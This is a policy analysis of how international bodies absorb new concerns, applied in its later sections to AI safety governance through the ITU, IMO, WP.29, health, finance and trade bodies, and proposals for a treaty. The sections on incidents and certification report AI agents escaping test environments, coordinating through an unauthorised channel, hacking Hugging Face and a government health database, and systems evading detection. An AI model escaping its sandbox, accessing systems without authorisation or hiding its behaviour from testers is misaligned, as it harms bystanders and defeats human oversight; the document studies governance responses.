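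A rule that covers several concerns at once may favour the strongest of them. Pollack and Hafner-Burton report that the European Commission required its departments to assess the economic, social and environmental effects of major proposals. From 2006 a board reviewed the drafts, and in 2009 it sent back 37%. The assessments became more thorough, but not on the environment. In a sample of 13 from the system's early years, ten covered economic effects in depth and only five considered the environment at all. The Commission's guidelines explained the economic part most clearly. The World Bank's ten separate standards avoid this problem, since a good score on labour cannot make up for a bad resettlement plan.

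### Consensus and weighted votes

The United States has more votes than any other member at the World Bank, one vote among many at the IMO and, like every other member, a veto at the WTO. Between 2017 and 2026 it stopped something it opposed at all three. The voting rules affected how much effort this took but did not determine whether the United States could do it.

At the WTO, the United States only had to keep refusing to appoint judges. At the World Bank, it needed the other directors to give way, and the expiry date of the action plan helped. At the IMO, it had to threaten other governments, and in October 2025 it won a delay to the proposed charge. The Maritime Executive reported that American officials celebrated this as a "win", but they had to oppose the charge again a year later because its supporters could have brought it back to a vote.

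Consensus also lets more members block a proposal. Developing countries kept labour standards out of the WTO in 1996, and India could veto an investment agreement that would not have bound it. But consensus protects permanent rules once members have adopted them, whereas the World Bank's weighted voting left its climate target vulnerable when its largest shareholder changed position.

### Shipping and the ozone treaty

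Shipping and refrigerants are the closest comparison, because in both cases governments tried to add a climate measure to an existing environmental treaty with very wide membership. The IMO had the better procedure, because it counts silence as consent, whereas each party to the ozone treaty had to ratify the HFC limits. Yet the HFC limits are in force, while the shipping charge has no agreed text.

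Procedure therefore cannot explain the difference. The main reason is that refrigerants were an easier problem, since substitutes were already on sale. The ozone treaty could also give reluctant countries later deadlines, which the IMO cannot do for ships.

### The six predictions against the record

1. Fit with the host's purpose. Most cases support this prediction. The World Bank accepted gender and climate as good economics, ICAO adopted offsets that cost airlines little, and internet engineers acted on surveillance once they saw it as a security problem. The Bank's safeguards make its loans less attractive to some borrowers, but its members insisted on them, which the prediction allows. Trade agreements do not bear on it, because governments write them from scratch. The difficulty is that advocates can create a fit. According to Hafner-Burton and Pollack, the Bank's first office on women,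 initially staffed by a sociologist, had little influence on lending. In 1985 an economist took over and the office began to produce studies of the returns on investing in women. The case for equality had changed more than the Bank had. A prediction that advocates can fulfil by rewording their argument is hard to refute.

2. Spillovers. The record is mixed. The ozone treaty's members took on HFCs because their own treaty had spread them, and the World Bank created its Inspection Panel after a dam it had financed did serious damage. But the Bank took up gender on the argument that equality helps growth, which is the kind of positive link that should not have been enough. Telecommunications standards can also harm privacy, and governments still have not made the ITU check for it. These cases count more against extending Johnson and Urpelainen's theory to small steps than against the theory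 itself, which concerns whole regimes.

3. Overlapping membership. The WTO's shrimp ruling contradicts part of this prediction. The judges used the outside treaties in the United States' favour, however, and no host enforced an outside standard against a major member that had rejected it. The World Bank's resistance to human rights treaties shows that overlap is not enough. The two gender cases hardly test the prediction.

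4. Forum shopping. Those who lost an argument did look elsewhere. Banks obtained their own variant of an encryption protocol, governments put into trade agreements what the WTO would not accept, and the EU charged ships itself. In each case the rules then diverged. The most powerful objector mostly behaved differently. The United States stayed in the World Bank, the IMO and the WTO and stopped what it disliked there, although it did refuse to sign the ITU's 2012 treaty. The prediction works best for actors that cannot block a decision.

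5. The secretariat's role. This prediction does well. World Bank presidents announced climate targets that bound no borrower, and WTO officials who hoped for a proposal on gender could not make one themselves. No staff obtained a binding rule against the wishes of most members. The WTO's judges came closest to an exception, but they were not staff, and the United States later shut down their court partly because it thought they were making rules. Trade agreements usually have no large permanent staff, so they do not bear on this.

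6. Dependence on powerful members. The climate target, the shipping charge and the WTO's non-binding declaration on women all support this prediction. Gao reports that the United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme for shipping, which is the kind of tool one would expect. The efficiency rules of 2011 come closest to contradicting it, because they bound China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia after all three had voted against them. But the rules asked little of shipyards. No host adopted and enforced a demanding rule over the sustained objection of its most powerful member.

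### States' interests as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation for much of this is that the strongest governments got what they wanted, and the choice of body made little difference. Pollack and Hafner-Burton acknowledge that this is a problem for their own theory, because governments choose the tools. The EU's most important political actors picked soft methods for gender and the environment even though evaluations favoured harder ones. On this view, members make targets voluntary on purpose.

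The timing also supports this. The World Bank adopted its 45% target in 2023 and dropped it in 2026 under the same voting rules, after a change of government in Washington. According to Gao, IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez also listed changes of government among the things that had affected his organisation's work.

Two comparisons suggest that outcomes depend on more than governments' interests. In June 2026 the World Bank's members dropped the Group-wide climate target but kept the one for IDA, its arm for the poorest countries. The members and their interests were the same, but IDA's target was part of a funding deal. In the second comparison, five governments voted against the ship efficiency rules and lost by 49 to 5. At the WTO, any one of them could have blocked the rules.

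The choice of body also affects which interests a government expresses, because raising a concern in a trade body means dealing with trade ministries. The most likely interpretation is that interests limit what a host body will accept, while the form of the commitment affects how much of it survives when those interests change. The evidence for the claim about form is limited, since it rests on only two comparisons.

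### What seven cases cannot settle

Researchers and journalists write about mainstreaming when it succeeds visibly or causes a fight. Quiet successes and concerns that never reached an agenda leave little trace. This bias probably makes these cases look more contentious than mainstreaming usually is. Gehring and Oberthür criticised earlier work on regimes for the same bias.

The seven cases are also not fully independent. Three come from the World Bank, and the same American administration was behind the latest setbacks at both the Bank and the IMO. Some of the scholars whose theories produced the predictions had already studied the WTO and the ozone treaty, so a match between prediction and outcome in those cases is weak confirmation. The HFC limits are a partial exception, because Johnson and Urpelainen published their theory four years before governments adopted the limits.

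Host bodies count their own outputs and seldom measure impact, so the lack of evidence on impact does not mean that nothing improved.

The hardest question is what a separate treaty would have achieved, because governments have rarely tried both mainstreaming and a separate treaty for the same problem. Hafner-Burton's study of repression comes closest to a comparison, because it covered both trade agreements and UN human rights treaties. Only the trade agreements with hard standards seemed to reduce repression, and Spilker and Böhmelt's reanalysis cast doubt on even that finding.

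## AI safety in existing sectoral bodies so far

Most sectoral bodies first encountered AI as part of something they already regulated. The forum that writes rules for car brakes, for example, can also write rules for the software that steers the car. Safety in these cases is a property of a component, because the software has a known job and a regulator can test whether it does that job without hurting anyone.

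Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model can draft a letter, run a factory's pumps or help somebody break into a hospital's network. The danger depends on what the model can do, how its developer trained it and who can use it. The developer decides most of this before any shipping company or bank buys access.

By December 2026 sectoral bodies had produced a fair amount of material on AI components, some of it binding, but no body appears to have required developers of frontier models to do anything before releasing them. Governments argued most openly at the ITU about how far a technical body should go in addressing AI.

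### Resolution 214

In 2022 the United States and Canada, and separately a group of European governments, asked the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest for a resolution on AI. Governments merged the drafts into Resolution 214. *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes the resolution as a global consensus on the ITU's activities and on shared expectations and concerns.

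In the ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), governments told the ITU to continue its work on AI that makes telecommunications more efficient and to encourage networks that can support AI. Both tasks had to stay within its "mandate and core competencies", and the Secretary-General had to report on them every year. The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "governance". It refers twice to "opportunities and challenges" but mentions hardly any challenge beyond unequal access to networks. It places no duties on companies that develop AI.

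Two later ITU conferences added similar resolutions. In 2024, Australia, Canada and the United States proposed one on technical standards in *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies*. In 2025, Egypt led the adoption of one on help for developing countries (MEA Tech Watch, *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*). A Chinese delegate led Asia-Pacific states in drafting APT's *New Res (AI)*, on standards to ensure AI "safety and trustworthiness". Even that draft covered only AI in telecommunications.

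### What the staff did with it

ITU staff worked on much more than network efficiency. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the ITU Council in March 2026, mentions more than 100 AI activities and more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation. Many of the standards treat AI as part of a network. They cover how to use it to predict call quality, balance traffic or monitor the radio spectrum, and how to measure the results.

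One study group has begun work closer to frontier AI, drafting security standards for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. If an agent logs in to an airline's system to change a passenger's flight, an identity standard could let the airline check which company runs the agent and whom it represents. That would help against impostors, but a properly identified agent can still do something its owner never asked for. In July 2026 the ITU also announced a focus group to develop ways of holding somebody accountable for what agents do, according to Compare the Cloud's *Geneva Digital Week closes with a new global AI governance body*. Focus groups only prepare material, and any standards that follow are voluntary.

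ITU staff also worked on AI governance. A training course launched in October 2025 taught participants from 33 countries to draw up five-year plans for governing AI. The ITU and UNESCO coordinate AI work across more than 60 UN entities, and this group wrote ethical principles for the UN system. The ITU also helps provide the secretariat for the scientific panel on AI and the yearly dialogue on AI governance that the UN General Assembly created.

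Resolution 214 alone would hardly justify all of the ITU's work on AI. The Secretary-General's report bases that work on "multiple ITU and United Nations (UN) resolutions". That is partly fair, because governments did vote for the panel and the dialogue, but staff expanded the work through training, meetings and voluntary standards, none of which binds a government or a company. The report also notes that the secretariat has asked for more money.

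### Six proposals for Doha

Governments could revise the resolution at the next Plenipotentiary Conference, in Doha in November 2026. The African Telecommunications Union (2026) listed the ITU's role in AI governance among the questions its members were considering. In June, EU ministers agreed on a modest position, set out in the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026). They supported the ITU's cooperation with other UN agencies on "trustworthy and human-centric AI", but wanted the ITU to stay within its mandate and avoid duplicating others' work.

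Six proposals to change Resolution 214 reached the conference. Rutkowski describes five as modest. Those five came from the African states, the European regional group CEPT, Australia, the Arab states, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

The sixth proposal, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI, not just machines cleverer than people, and in September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to do the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The ITU posted the proposal on 25 October, 15 days before the conference opened. It is the only one of 14 addenda listed without a title in the United States' *Proposals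 for the work of the Conference* (2026), though this may be a clerical slip.

The prohibition would have mattered more than the name. Read literally, it would have ended the governance course and the advice to regulators, and probably the ITU's part in running the UN dialogue. The passages on concerns had so little substance that deleting them would have changed little.

The United States had helped to write the 2022 resolution and had co-sponsored the 2024 proposal on standards. In February 2026, after a change of government, White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India (Common Dreams). That month the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against (AP, 2026). A similar reversal had already affected the World Bank's climate target.

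The American proposal has a reasonable argument behind it. A telecommunications agency has no obvious expertise in ethics, and its staff had an interest in finding new work as money grew tight. The EU also wanted the ITU to keep to its mandate, and the Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2026) takes a similar position. But a ban goes much further, because it would cover even the ethics or regulation of AI inside a telephone network, which is the ITU's own subject.

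### What came out of Doha

The United States has one vote at both the ITU and the IMO. CEPA, a Washington research institute, warned that "a vote of one does not win at the ITU", and that reflexively rejecting phrases would leave American delegates out of the discussion.

Governments reached an agreement on AI, but its wording is not public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 participating states signed the Final Acts, the collected decisions of the conference, and that only authorised ITU users can open the provisional text. Outsiders have only the announced priority, which Gibson reproduces. Governments want to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient networks, and help developing countries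 build skills.

Security and interoperability are new compared with the 2022 text. The emphasis on efficient networks and developing countries remains, and there is still no mention of the safety of AI models. The announcement uses the ordinary term "AI", so the American name probably failed, although the ITU's press office may have kept its usual vocabulary.

Whether the prohibition passed is harder to judge. The ITU could write security standards and train engineers even under a ban on governance work, so the announced priority does not rule one out. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reports that governments agreed to expand the ITU's AI work, which would be an odd description if they had also ended a large part of it. Most likely, the conference rejected a general ban and avoided the word "governance" so that each side could accept the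 result, though the Final Acts could still show otherwise.

A binding rule was never close to being adopted. In October 2025 a participant in the expert group on the ITU's telecommunications treaty submitted HILL's *Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which asked for treaty provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunications, but the EU opposed any substantive revision of the treaty.

### Rules for components

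Other sectoral bodies have mostly avoided arguments of this kind, because they kept to AI within their own fields.

| Field | Main instrument | Date | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary version due in May 2026 | Not until a compulsory version, due to take effect in 2032 |
| Road vehicles | UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | Yes, in countries that apply it |
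| Aviation | ICAO's general airworthiness standards | Older than modern AI | Yes, unless a country notifies a difference |
| Medical devices | Regulators' principles for machine learning | January 2025 | No |
| Health | WHO guidance on large multimodal models | January 2024 | No |
| Finance | Reports and a newsletter on AI | 2022 to 2025 | No |
| Trade | AI article in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement | In force since 2021 | Only as a duty to "endeavour" |

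The IMO spent years on its code for ships controlled by computers or by people on shore. An operator has to define the conditions in which the ship may sail itself, assess what could go wrong, and plan what the ship will do if its software or its connection fails. A human master must stay responsible and able to intervene, but need not be on board. IMO members decided in 2025 to start with a voluntary code, gather experience, and adopt the compulsory version by July 2030. That is slow, but probably sensible while few such ships are at sea. The work has been much less contentious than the talks on charging ships for their emissions, partly because no large exporter stands to lose from it.

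The strictest rules are for cars, and governments write them in a UN forum known as WP.29. Its Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance while the driver does something else. Before selling such a car, a manufacturer must undergo an audit and pass tests. The system must avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. When it reaches its limits, it must prompt the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, it must stop the car. It must also record when it was in control.

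The rule works better because approval in one country counts in all the countries that apply the regulation, so a manufacturer gains access to many markets by complying once. It also helps that a new regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, a procedure much like the IMO's. However, the United States and China have not joined this agreement, and American manufacturers certify their own cars. In January 2026 a WP.29 working party approved drafts of wider rules for automated driving, which the full forum was due to consider in June. Manufacturers would have to present a documented argument that the system is safe and report on its performance in traffic. One version of the rules is for countries that approve cars before sale, and another is for those, like the United States, that do not.

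Learned software has trouble meeting aviation's strict rules. Regulators traditionally expect a manufacturer to trace every piece of critical software back to a written requirement, which doesn't work for a neural network because it learns its individual steps from data. ICAO seems to have few, if any, standards written for machine learning. Regional regulators have moved first. The EU's aviation safety agency published guidance on systems that assist pilots or work alongside them, and in November 2025 it consulted on its first technical specifications for AI. Until regulators settle on a method, the old requirement acts as a barrier to learned software, which may be the safest outcome for passengers even if no one planned it.

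Medical regulators cooperate through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the American, European, Japanese and Chinese authorities. Under its ten principles of January 2025, manufacturers should, among other things, test a device on different patients from those whose data trained it, make sure that both groups resemble the patients it will be used on, and monitor it after sale. If a skin cancer detector learned mostly from pale skin, testing it on more pale skin would not show how well it works on darker skin. The principles are not binding, but the national regulators who wrote them can apply them when deciding whether to approve a device. They may therefore change manufacturers' behaviour more than a binding text that nobody enforces.

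### Finance and trade

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the large economies, published a report on AI in November 2024. The Board was concerned that many banks would depend on the same few suppliers, that similar models would lead them to buy and sell at the same time, and that AI would help fraudsters and hackers. A follow-up report in October 2025 covered how authorities can monitor banks' dependence on these suppliers. Neither report imposes requirements on banks.

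In 2022 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, issued a newsletter on AI that discussed whether banks can explain their models' decisions. The committee's newsletters do not constitute new guidance. The committee has also drawn up principles on banks' reliance on outside suppliers, under which a bank remains responsible for work it outsources. A bank that rents a chatbot is therefore responsible for it, while the company that made the chatbot is not accountable to the committee.

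Trade agreements contain promises about AI, but they are weak. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, each government "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe and responsible AI. A step as small as holding a seminar would probably meet this obligation.

Some more binding trade clauses can restrict AI safety regulation. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from requiring a foreign company to hand over its source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling the software. Regulators may still ask for it in a specific investigation or inspection. If Canada made every developer of a frontier model hand over its training code before release, the United States could object that this was a general condition of sale. Canada could answer that examining each model is an inspection,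 or rely on the agreement's exceptions for security and health. Nobody has tested these arguments, and it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as source code. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting such clauses in WTO talks, saying that governments needed room to regulate, and the text that emerged in 2024 leaves them out.

### Who deals with the models themselves

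The World Health Organization has gone furthest in addressing the companies that develop general-purpose models. Its January 2024 guidance covers large multimodal models, which can handle text, images and other data, and makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and health services. It recommends that governments have an agency assess and approve such models for use in health care, and require independent audits after release where a model is used on a large scale. The recommendations are voluntary and, as WHO's mandate requires, justified by effects on health. A model that gives sound medical advice would therefore satisfy most of them even if it also helped people write malicious software.

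The Financial Stability Board also mentioned that AI systems could act outside legal and ethical limits in ways that harm financial stability. This is a frontier safety problem, though the board did not call it one and treated it as one of many risks to markets. The ITU's work on AI agents touches on the subject through network security.

One could reply that rules for components will eventually reach frontier models, because a model has to act through something and can do less harm if ships, cars and banks are well protected. This argument works well for many accidents. For example, if a shipping company used a general-purpose model to plan the course of a remotely controlled vessel, under the IMO's code it would have to limit what the model can do and keep a person able to override it. Both measures would help even if the model behaved badly.

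But the shipping company cannot see how the developer trained the model or what tests it failed. A large buyer could ask for this information in its contract, while a small one has to accept the terms offered. The developer might also change the model after the company has finished its risk assessment. Component rules put the duty on whoever uses the model, often the party that knows least about it.

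Other harms involve no regulated product. In 2026 OpenAI notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, of activity that had targeted the agency's system more than 16,000 times. Arete News calls it a "rogue AI" incident, and a senior UN official described the organisation as the victim of a rogue AI model. Better rules for ships, cars or medical devices would have made no difference. UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting, but neither it nor any other body described here has the power to require an AI company to report.

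## Existing bodies or a new treaty for AI safety

Governments could give an international body power over AI developers by extending the mandates of existing bodies, by creating an AI agency under a treaty, or by combining the two. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new institutions and conceded that recent trends push governments towards adapting the ones they have. Most people on both sides of the debate argue by analogy with nuclear power, aviation or climate. The record of mainstreaming can test some of those analogies, though none of the seven cases involved a technology that changes as fast as AI.

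### The case for existing bodies

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a body for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Within a year the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper instead predicts a regime complex, a set of institutions with nobody in charge overall, that would have four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security. Governments would mostly extend the mandates of existing bodies, and could choose different members for each job. The paper acknowledges that this arrangement will leave gaps, and that governments unhappy with one body can turn to another.

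Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, reach a similar view because they think the alternatives are unrealistic. Nuclear inspectors can track scarce materials, but AI has no such physical bottleneck and affects almost every field. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by which time states agreed on the danger. Roberts and colleagues would rather have existing bodies share information and align their goals, with the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, supplying expertise for now.

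Their main precedent is climate policy. After the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, governments, cities and companies stopped waiting for one central agreement and acted in many places at once. This precedent looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the World Bank has dropped its climate target and the IMO has twice put off its charge on ships. Their evidence on AI is not encouraging either. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on tools for carrying it out.

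### The case for one institution

In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp weighed the arguments for and against centralising AI governance. A single body can concentrate political authority, and it spares poor countries and campaign groups the expense of following many forums. The ITU's record supports the second point, because fees and technical drafts kept most critics of its facial recognition standards from taking part. But states take years to create a central body and may then be unable to update its mandate. Fewer states also join a body with demanding rules. Cihon and colleagues warned that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation.

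The worry about outdated mandates is reasonable but can be overstated. Members of the ozone treaty extended it to HFCs, though this took seven years, which would be a very long time in AI.

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar, proposes a treaty body in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that would set safety standards for civilian AI, monitor compliance, run incident reporting and pay for technology transfer. Without one, Huang expects developers to drift towards the country with the weakest rules. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, proposes a much narrower treaty that would cover only the risk of a global catastrophe. It would leave out human rights and other values on which governments disagree, so that rivals could sign it.

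### What governments have set up

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments, companies and campaigners together for two days a year. Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) points out that the Dialogue does not negotiate and that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. Its first session opened in Geneva in July 2026.

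The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after it first met, and warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of harm is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority unless they balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

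The US delegate, explaining the American vote against the panel's members, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said Washington would not hand authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, AP reported. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that a focus on speculative risks protects established firms and invites "tyrannical control", according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*. These are fair objections to an agency with inspectors and licences, but they are much weaker against a panel that writes reports. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*), and he repeated this in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls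 for safety cooperation* (2026).

China has started its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but not the United States. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an effort to shape governance outside the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions neither inspections nor binding standards. President Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. So far WAICO looks more like a development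 organisation than the regulator Huang proposes under the same name.

A third group of countries has jointly called for stronger controls on the most powerful AI systems, but it includes neither the United States nor China (The Hague Insider, September 2026, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*). In November, Canada and other governments signed a Paris Declaration on AI safety alongside developers including Anthropic and OpenAI (Nichols 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

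After a summit in September, Washington and Beijing nonetheless announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a November dialogue on risks (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They could not agree on what to call the subject, which the White House statement refers to as "SI", for super intelligence, and the Chinese statement as AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

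### Certifying an AI system in a ship or a medical device

Existing bodies are the obvious hosts for this requirement. The IMO is already preparing a compulsory code for autonomous ships, and national regulators already decide whether a medical device may go on sale. The first prediction, that a host acts on a concern that fits its purpose, applies very well to the IMO because preventing collisions is already part of its work. The risk of forum shopping is small at sea, because IMO rules apply to a ship whatever its flag. The risk is larger for devices, because international principles are voluntary and a manufacturer can launch first in a country with lax approval.

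A certificate would prove less than it seems to. Suppose a navigation system completes 3,000 simulated encounters with other vessels without causing a collision. A system that failed once in 1,000 encounters would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.999^3,000), so the examiner can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is lower. That reasoning breaks down if real traffic differs from the simulation, if the supplier later updates the model, or if the system behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council in September that some systems had tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

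Dilution would most likely take the form of a standard safety document that every supplier learns to write, much as World Bank staff learned what earned the gender tag. Regulators would probably also leave the model's training out of their requirements, because the shipowner can't find out how the developer trained it.

A few countries with large ship registries, such as Liberia and Panama, could help to block a compulsory rule under the IMO's usual procedure. The United States has little reason to object to a code that covers only ships, but it could object if the code required an American developer's training records. I think a binding rule for ships is likely, as are binding rules for devices in some countries, but neither is likely to cover the model itself.

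### When a model under test breaks into other systems

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN panel gave a detailed account in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same month, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its own models broke into real systems during security tests. Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases.

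It is hard to say which international body should deal with such a failure. Rules for components put duties on whoever sells or uses a product, but the Hugging Face case involved no product or customer. A developer was running a test, and the agents entered a bystander's systems.

The ITU works on network security, and its planned identity standards would help a website recognise a legitimate agent, but an agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to present credentials. By the International Court of Justice's reasoning, the World Health Organization could address the health effects of a breach of a health database, but not whether the developer should have run the test. Cybercrime treaties mostly deal with intentional break-ins, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI intended one.

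That leaves the Security Council, which can bind states. In September, France convened the Council's first meeting on safety risks from advanced AI. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and Kratsios told the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

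In practice, the job falls to whichever government has power over the company. The United States could regulate most of these developers directly. The European Commission can use access to the EU market as leverage, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some lawyers think the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such testing, so even the most active regulator may be unable to punish the failure.

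### Reporting serious incidents across sectors

Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also asked for fast and accurate reporting. This is a more modest request than inspection, but it could reveal problems that separate regulators might miss. Suppose one company's model runs in ship navigation, hospital scanners and bank payments, and a flaw makes it occasionally ignore an instruction to stop. The IMO, medical regulators and bank supervisors each hear of three cases, which they could mistake for ordinary faults. A register that recorded which model was involved would show that all nine cases had the same cause.

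Sectoral bodies could do most of this cheaply by adding the names of the AI model and its developer to the accident reports they already collect. The closest precedent is the World Customs Organization's change to its customs codes for the endangered species convention. There is no place to combine the reports, but the UN panel could do it as a voluntary service. The prediction about secretariats suggests that experts and staff can get that far without the support of powerful members. Compulsory reporting by developers would probably need that support. It would also be the only way to learn of incidents in testing, which no shipping or banking regulator would see.

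Dilution would begin with the definition of a "serious" incident. A company that must report serious incidents has a strong incentive to classify its own as less than serious, and Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do. Under the ozone treaty, scientists can check governments' reports against measurements of the air. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a report from the victim. Hugging Face and UNCTAD, the UN trade and development agency whose system came under attack this year, can report what happened to them whether or not the developer does. But victims notice only some intrusions, and no outsider would see a model misbehave entirely inside a company's own network.

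The United States and China could each refuse a global system, but both have accepted a bilateral channel, which suggests that they object more to supervision by others than to sharing news. According to Wu, the Chinese statement on the channel was a page long and gave few details. A voluntary or bilateral arrangement within a few years seems more likely than not, but the evidence gives little reason to expect a worldwide reporting requirement for developers.

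### Limiting or inspecting frontier training

The third requirement would oblige developers to declare large training runs, admit inspectors, or stop at some level of capability until tests show that going further is safe. No sectoral body has a mandate close to this. One that tried would face the objection that it was exceeding its mandate, which defeated the World Health Organization's request for an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The United States has already proposed barring the ITU from any work on AI governance.

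Powerful members matter more in AI safety than in any of the earlier cases. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Either country's refusal would be enough to prevent an effective treaty. Camelli and de Mooij cite ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none. A treaty between the American and Chinese governments would therefore cover most of the problem, while one among those 150 countries would limit almost nothing. Roberts and colleagues concede that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks.

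That concentration also weakens their claim that AI has no physical bottleneck. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Bayer doubts that chips or models can serve as a control point, because developers can copy or steal what they need. She proposes an artificial one, a central register of the interfaces through which advanced models connect to other software, with access keys that the authorities could suspend. Such a register would not have alerted the authorities to the Hugging Face agents, because they were still in testing and got out by routes that nobody had approved.

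Any agreement between governments would probably be reduced during negotiation to a duty to declare training runs, with developers testing their own models. Inspectors would struggle to do more. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, and Chatham House estimates that a leading laboratory spends more than that in a week.

A more ambitious agreement may still be possible for two reasons. The first is that some developers might support it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the Security Council for verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. Industry support helped the HFC limits through the US Senate, and American developers might likewise welcome a rule that also bound their Chinese competitors. The second is that developers want customers in countries that have no frontier developers of their own. Those countries could refuse to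 admit uninspected models, as port states refused ships that broke the oil pollution rules. The US response to the shipping charge suggests that such a coalition would face tariff threats, which many IMO members did not withstand.

We can be fairly confident that sectoral bodies will not host this requirement, but much less confident in any forecast about a treaty, because none of the seven cases concerned an industry that the two strongest states both regard as vital to their security.

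### Frameworks, protocols and talks that stall

Several proposals combine the two approaches. Huang suggests a framework convention to set up the institution and define its general aims, followed by protocols with specific duties as agreement grows. Camelli and de Mooij would gather scattered initiatives into one instrument with six annexes, the first of which would set out a common method for evaluating frontier models. Bayer would start with catastrophic risk and add optional protocols later.

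Sectoral bodies could then refer to the central text. If a protocol defined a valid evaluation of a general-purpose model, the IMO could require one for any such model that steers a ship, without judging the model itself. This would fix the main weakness of component rules and give developers a commercial reason to have their models evaluated. The ITU's engineers and the IMO's naval architects would still be working within their expertise.

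Huang and Bayer disagree about what to put first. Huang's plan includes a technology transfer fund and shared computing power, which might win over developing countries as the ozone fund did. However, developing countries do not train frontier models, and the consent of the countries that do is harder to get. Bayer's narrow treaty targets the governments that matter most for training, but it would require them to be transparent about the systems they most want to keep secret. She may underestimate how much they would lose by agreeing.

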